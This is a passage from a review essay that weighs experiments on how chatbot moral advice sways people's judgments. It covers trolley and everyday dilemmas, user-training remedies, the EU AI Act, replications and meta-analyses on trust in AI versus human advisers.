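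A more serious difficulty for the team is that the advice may also be good. In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues showed people replies to twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, written either by GPT-4 or by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column. Readers who did not know the source found the two about equally useful, but preferred GPT-4's reply 57 percent of the time when they had to choose. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger result with the later model GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

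High ratings don't establish that advice is sound. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar study, attributes such ratings to the way the models write. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, but they acknowledge that their readers still judged content and style together. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations closely tracked those of 940 people, but that it judged good acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly.

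Still, readers prefer a chatbot's advice to a professional's when they do not know which is which, so it is hard to maintain that chatbots have no merit as advisers. The team's remaining objection is that a chatbot cannot take responsibility, and ratings of its advice cannot refute that.

### Training users

The team has proposed digital literacy as a remedy since the 2022 abstract of *Zombies in the Loop?*, by Uhl, Krügel and Ostermaier, but has not trained anyone in any of its experiments. In the 2025 preprint, Krügel and colleagues write that a basic understanding of how chatbots work "may be enough" for critical and responsible use.

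The die-roll experiment is evidence against this. Leib and colleagues told participants that the algorithm produces text by predicting the next word, much like predictive text on a smartphone, which is the idea behind the term "stochastic parrot". Participants who read this explanation and knew that their dishonest advice came from the algorithm still reported an average roll of 4.61, compared with 3.98 without advice. A basic understanding was clearly not enough to prevent this, although reading a paragraph is not the same as taking a course, and these participants had a financial reason to ignore what they had read.

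A proper course might do more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They then scored higher on a test of AI literacy than a control group (55.22 against 51.44), with a particularly large gain in understanding data. But their scores were not statistically significantly higher on the items about recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42) and its influence (5.50 against 5.37). The training evidently taught people how the models work, but the scores show little sign that it made them better at noticing when a model is persuading them. The scores do not measure resistance to persuasion, which may improve even if recognition does not.

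Knowledge of the subject might protect users more than knowledge of the machine. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with laypeople who made decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without explanation, the tutors were wrong in 66 percent of cases and the laypeople in 75.5 percent. The tutors may have differed from the laypeople in other ways, and their advantage disappeared when the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting the relevant text. If ethical literacy protects people as much as teaching experience protected the tutors, the benefit will be modest.

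Krügel and colleagues write that once people have ethical literacy, a critical approach to AI "will come naturally". The pilot study by Meincke and colleagues included a small panel of ethics scholars and clergy, who presumably had well-considered moral convictions. The panel chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 55.5 percent of the time, though with so few experts this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The panelists did not know which advice came from the machine, so the result is weak evidence of how far they would trust a chatbot. But it suggests that ethical expertise won't lead people to reject a chatbot's advice on its merits.

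Researchers could test the remedy directly by training a random half of their participants and then giving everyone advice. The die-roll task would suit this test because it has a right answer. Successful training would weaken the effect of advice to lie without making people ignore advice to be honest. If advice merely influenced the trained half less, that would not show that the training had worked, because people who had only learned to distrust all machines would also be less influenced.

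### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure, human oversight and AI literacy. The 2021 draft, which Leib and colleagues cite, already required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The version adopted in 2024 keeps this rule in Article 50, with an exception where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Under Article 14, high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, must have human oversight, and overseers should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That addresses credulity, but the overseers in the power-to-take game were opportunists who understood the machine's request. Under Article 4, companies that supply or use AI must take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. This duty does not cover members of the public who ask a chatbot for moral advice at home, whom the team most wants to train.

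## Tests by other researchers and the case against trolley problems

### What trolley problems can show

The team measured ChatGPT's influence only with trolley problems, which many psychologists consider a poor guide to how people make moral decisions in real life. *Revisiting External Validity* (2014), by Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, collects the objections. The scenarios are unlike anything most people will face, and readers often find them funny, especially the bridge scenario. Amused readers may not think about them as they would about a real moral problem.

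In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether answers to trolley dilemmas predict what people do. Participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They were told that a machine would give the five a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine was fake, and no mouse was harmed. Of these participants, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of a separate group that only read about the choice said they would. Participants' answers to a set of ordinary trolley-style dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button.

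In a 2019 commentary that the team cites, Plunkett and Greene replied that Bostyn and colleagues had overlooked studies in which answers to sacrificial dilemmas correlated with real behaviour. They also argued that the dilemmas are more useful for separating the mental processes behind moral judgment than for predicting behaviour. Vision scientists similarly use optical illusions that people don't encounter in everyday life to study how vision works. In another reply, Evans and Brandt questioned whether people's moral preferences had predicted hypothetical choices about the mice better than real ones.

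Bostyn and colleagues asked whether a verdict predicts an action, whereas the team asks whether advice changes a verdict. A dilemma that fails the first test could still be adequate for the second, so this dispute matters less to the team's work than the complaint about seriousness. People who don't much care about an answer have little reason to resist a suggestion, so a silly dilemma could exaggerate the influence of advice. Plunkett and Greene's defence does not answer this complaint, because the team wants to warn ordinary users as well as study mental processes.

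### Criticism of the team's own experiments

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, pointed out that the team's ChatGPT experiments had no group without advice, so the data cannot show whether the advice in favour or the advice against influenced participants. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked whether the effect would hold in less famous dilemmas, and with arguments of equal length and comparable ethical appeal on both sides. The team's later finding that recommendations without arguments are just as influential partly answers the point about length.

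The most direct criticism comes from Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They object that the team's participants read a fixed text instead of interacting with a chatbot, and that hardly anyone will ask a chatbot whether to sacrifice a stranger. They say people are much more likely to ask what they owe their family, or whether they may put themselves first. This criticism is fair to the ChatGPT studies, but the team's 2022 study used a case about a recruiter and his friend, which is close to the kind of question Landes and colleagues have in mind.

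### The bridge dilemma in Japan

Ikeda repeated the team's experiment in Japan and got a conflicting result. He randomly assigned 1,814 people to one of four questions, two of which were the switch and bridge dilemmas. Each person read advice favoring one of the two options. GPT-4 had written all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an expert. Ikeda chose texts that eight students had rated as similarly persuasive. For comparison, he used 111 people from an earlier survey who had received no advice. Of these, 50.5 percent thought it right to pull the lever and 22.5 percent thought it right to push the stranger.

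Advice influenced people's judgments in the switch dilemma, whoever had supposedly given it. In the bridge dilemma, where the team had found its largest effect, the five groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.306). This test across all the groups is less sensitive than directly comparing the two directions of advice, but low sensitivity alone does not explain the conflict. Even if the direction of the advice accounted for all the variation in the test, approval would have differed by only about 10 points between people advised to push and people advised not to, and the true effect is unlikely to exceed 20 points. The team had found differences of 38 to 59 points for the bridge.

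Ikeda writes that the difference came to light only because he had included a group without advice, but that can't be the explanation. Such a group is useful for showing where people started, but adding it does not shrink the gap between the two groups that read opposite advice, so it can't reduce an influence of 38 points to none. Ikeda's group is also an imperfect baseline, because he recruited it separately and its members answered several other questionnaires at the same time.

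Ikeda also suggests that, for cultural reasons, Japanese participants may be especially resistant to arguments for an act as repellent as pushing someone off a bridge. However, he cites research that found no difference between Asia and the West on trolley problems, which fits poorly with this explanation. His own results may point to a difference, since only half of his participants approved of using the switch, compared with the 84 to 92 percent of the team's American participants who said they would divert the trolley. But advice could sway Japanese participants about the switch, so culture would have to block its influence only in the bridge dilemma. That is possible, but nobody has tested it with the same materials in both countries.

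The wording of the advice seems less likely to explain the different results. Ikeda's participants read advice written for their specific dilemma, whereas Ostermaier and his colleagues used general answers about sacrificing one person to save five. If anything, this should have made Ikeda's advice more persuasive.

The team excluded most of its recruits, which may have inflated its results, whereas Ikeda reports no such exclusions. Inattentive participants may have weakened the effect he measured, but they should then have weakened it in the switch dilemma too.

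Wolff's (2026) *What Should (A)I Do?* gives another reason to doubt the size of the team's bridge effect. Across nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice to respect the rule against killing reliably influenced people, whereas utilitarian advice had little effect. The team's first experiment shows nearly the reverse if Americans without advice approve of pushing about as often as Ikeda's participants did. In that case, ChatGPT's advice against pushing changed almost nothing (25 percent approved after reading it), and its advice to push raised approval by about 40 points. Wolff's results and Ikeda's differ in some details, but neither suggests that a few sentences from a chatbot will persuade a large share of people to push.

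### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues ran three studies in the United Kingdom with dilemmas that people might bring to a chatbot. In one dilemma, somebody has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 participants read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option, and participants were told that it came from ChatGPT or from Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a PhD. They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

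Selfish advice made participants' answers more selfish by 13 to 15 points, whether it was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT. The difference in effect between the two advisers was only about 2 points, though the margin of error was about 11. Participants nevertheless rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 versus 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

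These numbers are close to the team's from 2022, when advice from an algorithm modelled on impartial humans moved decisions about friends and strangers by 13 points and advice from an impartial human moved them by 16. Measured by choices for the friend, the algorithm's influence was 14 points. Both groups of researchers therefore found an influence of around 14 points with less exotic dilemmas, a good deal less than the team found with the bridge dilemma. Trolley problems may well have exaggerated the influence of machine advice, but they probably did not create it. Landes and colleagues also excluded only 13 of their 202 recruits, so the exclusion problem hardly affects their results.

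In the second study, 490 participants used a working language model. They first answered either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then had three exchanges with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either helpful or useless. The useless version's advice for somebody whose teammates were not doing their share, for example, was to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants then saw advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. This final advice was the same for both versions and came from text GPT-4o had generated for the first study, not from the live chatbot.

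On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. This difference had no detectable effect on how much the chatbot's next advice influenced them. Selfish and altruistic advice moved their answers about 24 points apart when the chatbot had been helpful and about 29 points apart when it had been useless. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so a poor record could have reduced the chatbot's influence by at most about 5 points. The effect sizes do not represent everyday dilemmas in general, because Landes and colleagues had picked two on which ChatGPT's advice had an effect in the first study.

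This result supports the team's view that people do not make a machine earn their trust before they follow its advice. It also makes the 2022 finding about the convict harder to explain, since it is unclear why a criminal record would put people off when a record of absurd advice does not. People may discount advice from someone of bad character but not from an incompetent adviser, or flaws in the design of the convict comparison may have produced the 2022 finding.

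### Whether reasons matter

In their third study, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd reasons. The advice without reasons also restated the dilemma in neutral terms to match the others in length. The absurd reasons were that laptops were about to become sentient and that aliens were monitoring the internet for fair laptop sales.

Answers became about 7 points more selfish after advice without reasons and, based on the averages that Landes and colleagues report, about 10 points more selfish after advice with good reasons. They found no significant difference between the two and conclude that good reasons do not make advice more persuasive. The result is too imprecise to establish this, because the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. Good reasons might have added nothing or might have doubled the effect. The team's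 own experiment is better evidence because it had more participants and a much larger effect for the reasons to add to. Together, the two studies still make it unlikely that reasons account for most of the advice's effect.

Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from what the chatbot had recommended. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire before collecting the data, and they urge caution about it. The evidence is much stronger that absurd reasons made the advice less persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues suggest that people check whether advice looks good enough and defer to it if they see no obvious mistake.

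This is somewhat reassuring, but the check caught reasons that no current chatbot would give. The study did not include the more worrying kind, which are plausible but wrong, such as a one-sided account of what a relative is owed. The idea of a quick check also explains more than the team's idea that people want to escape from a dilemma, because people took advice even about selling a laptop to an uncle, which is hardly an agonising choice.

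One experiment suggests, contrary to the team's finding, that giving reasons makes people more likely to follow a machine's advice. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had participants in Russia answer trolley-style dilemmas aloud after hearing a robotic voice give its answer. Participants believed that the voice belonged to an autonomous AI, but a researcher was playing recordings. Those who heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification conformed substantially more than those who heard only the answer. The difference was large (0.8 standard deviations), but the three groups who heard other answers had only about 40 people each. The measure is also hard to interpret because Venerina and colleagues count answers close to the control group's as conformity, although they had scripted the voice to contradict what the control group typically said.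 Their result justifies repeating the team's experiment with spoken advice and better arguments, but does not yet justify rejecting the team's finding.

### Stated trust and actual influence

In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people mostly say they trust a person's moral advice more than a machine's. In the first study, about a thousand people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. They then read the same recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame somebody more for following it. Even among participants who agreed with the advice, those advised by the AI thought they were less likely to agree with their adviser next time.

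Myers and Everett call this algorithm aversion. But participants in their first study gave their own judgment before they saw the advice and could not revise it afterward, so the study did not measure how much weight they gave the advice.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Claessens and colleagues, examined both trust in advice and its influence on judgments. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than to the greatest good. Everett worked on this study and the other two, so the three are not independent. But Ikeda found something similar in Japan, where people's stated trust in AI did not predict whether they changed their answers. People who habitually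 doubt their own decisions were more likely to change them, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or from an expert. Ikeda relied on participants' own accounts of how they would have answered without advice, which is an unreliable measure, but the result fits the team's suspicion that people rely on advice when they are unsure.

People can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice without contradicting themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to somebody, from reliance, acting on what they recommend. A question about trust makes people think about the adviser in general, but a dilemma presents a single recommendation, which they can follow while still believing that computers know nothing about morality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not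 trust the morals of a computer." Comments like this are poor evidence that the computer had no influence.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give less support to the idea that machines and people have equal influence. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a modest average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies. An aversion of that size would be easy to miss in a moral advice experiment. On the scale that Landes and colleagues used, it is about 7 points, well within the 11-point margin on their comparison of ChatGPT with the philosopher. Their second study shows convincingly that a chatbot's reputation hardly matters, but it did not include a human adviser.

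A second meta-analysis, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, covered 163 studies and tried to explain why some find aversion to AI and others appreciation. Its explanation is that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a person. On that account, people seem likely to prefer a person for moral advice. Participants also favoured AI more when they saw only one kind of adviser, as in the team's experiments, than when they could compare the two.

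The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a third meta-analysis, which seems at first to contradict Landes and colleagues. People rated AI and human advice about equally when they were only evaluating it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with them personally. Vignettes about a trolley or somebody else's laptop have very little to do with the reader. People might therefore give a machine's advice less weight than a person's when their own relatives are involved, and vignette experiments would miss this. However, participants in the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues were deciding for themselves, with money at stake, and dishonest advice from the AI corrupted them as much as dishonest advice from a person.

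Distrust of AI may affect whether people seek its advice more than how they judge the advice once they read it. When Meincke and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI on a dilemma from The Ethicist, they chose the AI in only 27.4 percent of cases. In another group, which saw both pieces of advice with their sources, people rated the AI's as more useful in 46.8 percent of cases. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they asked the two groups slightly different questions, which may account for some of the gap. Still, people who never ask a chatbot for moral advice won't be influenced by it unless the chatbot offers advice unasked.
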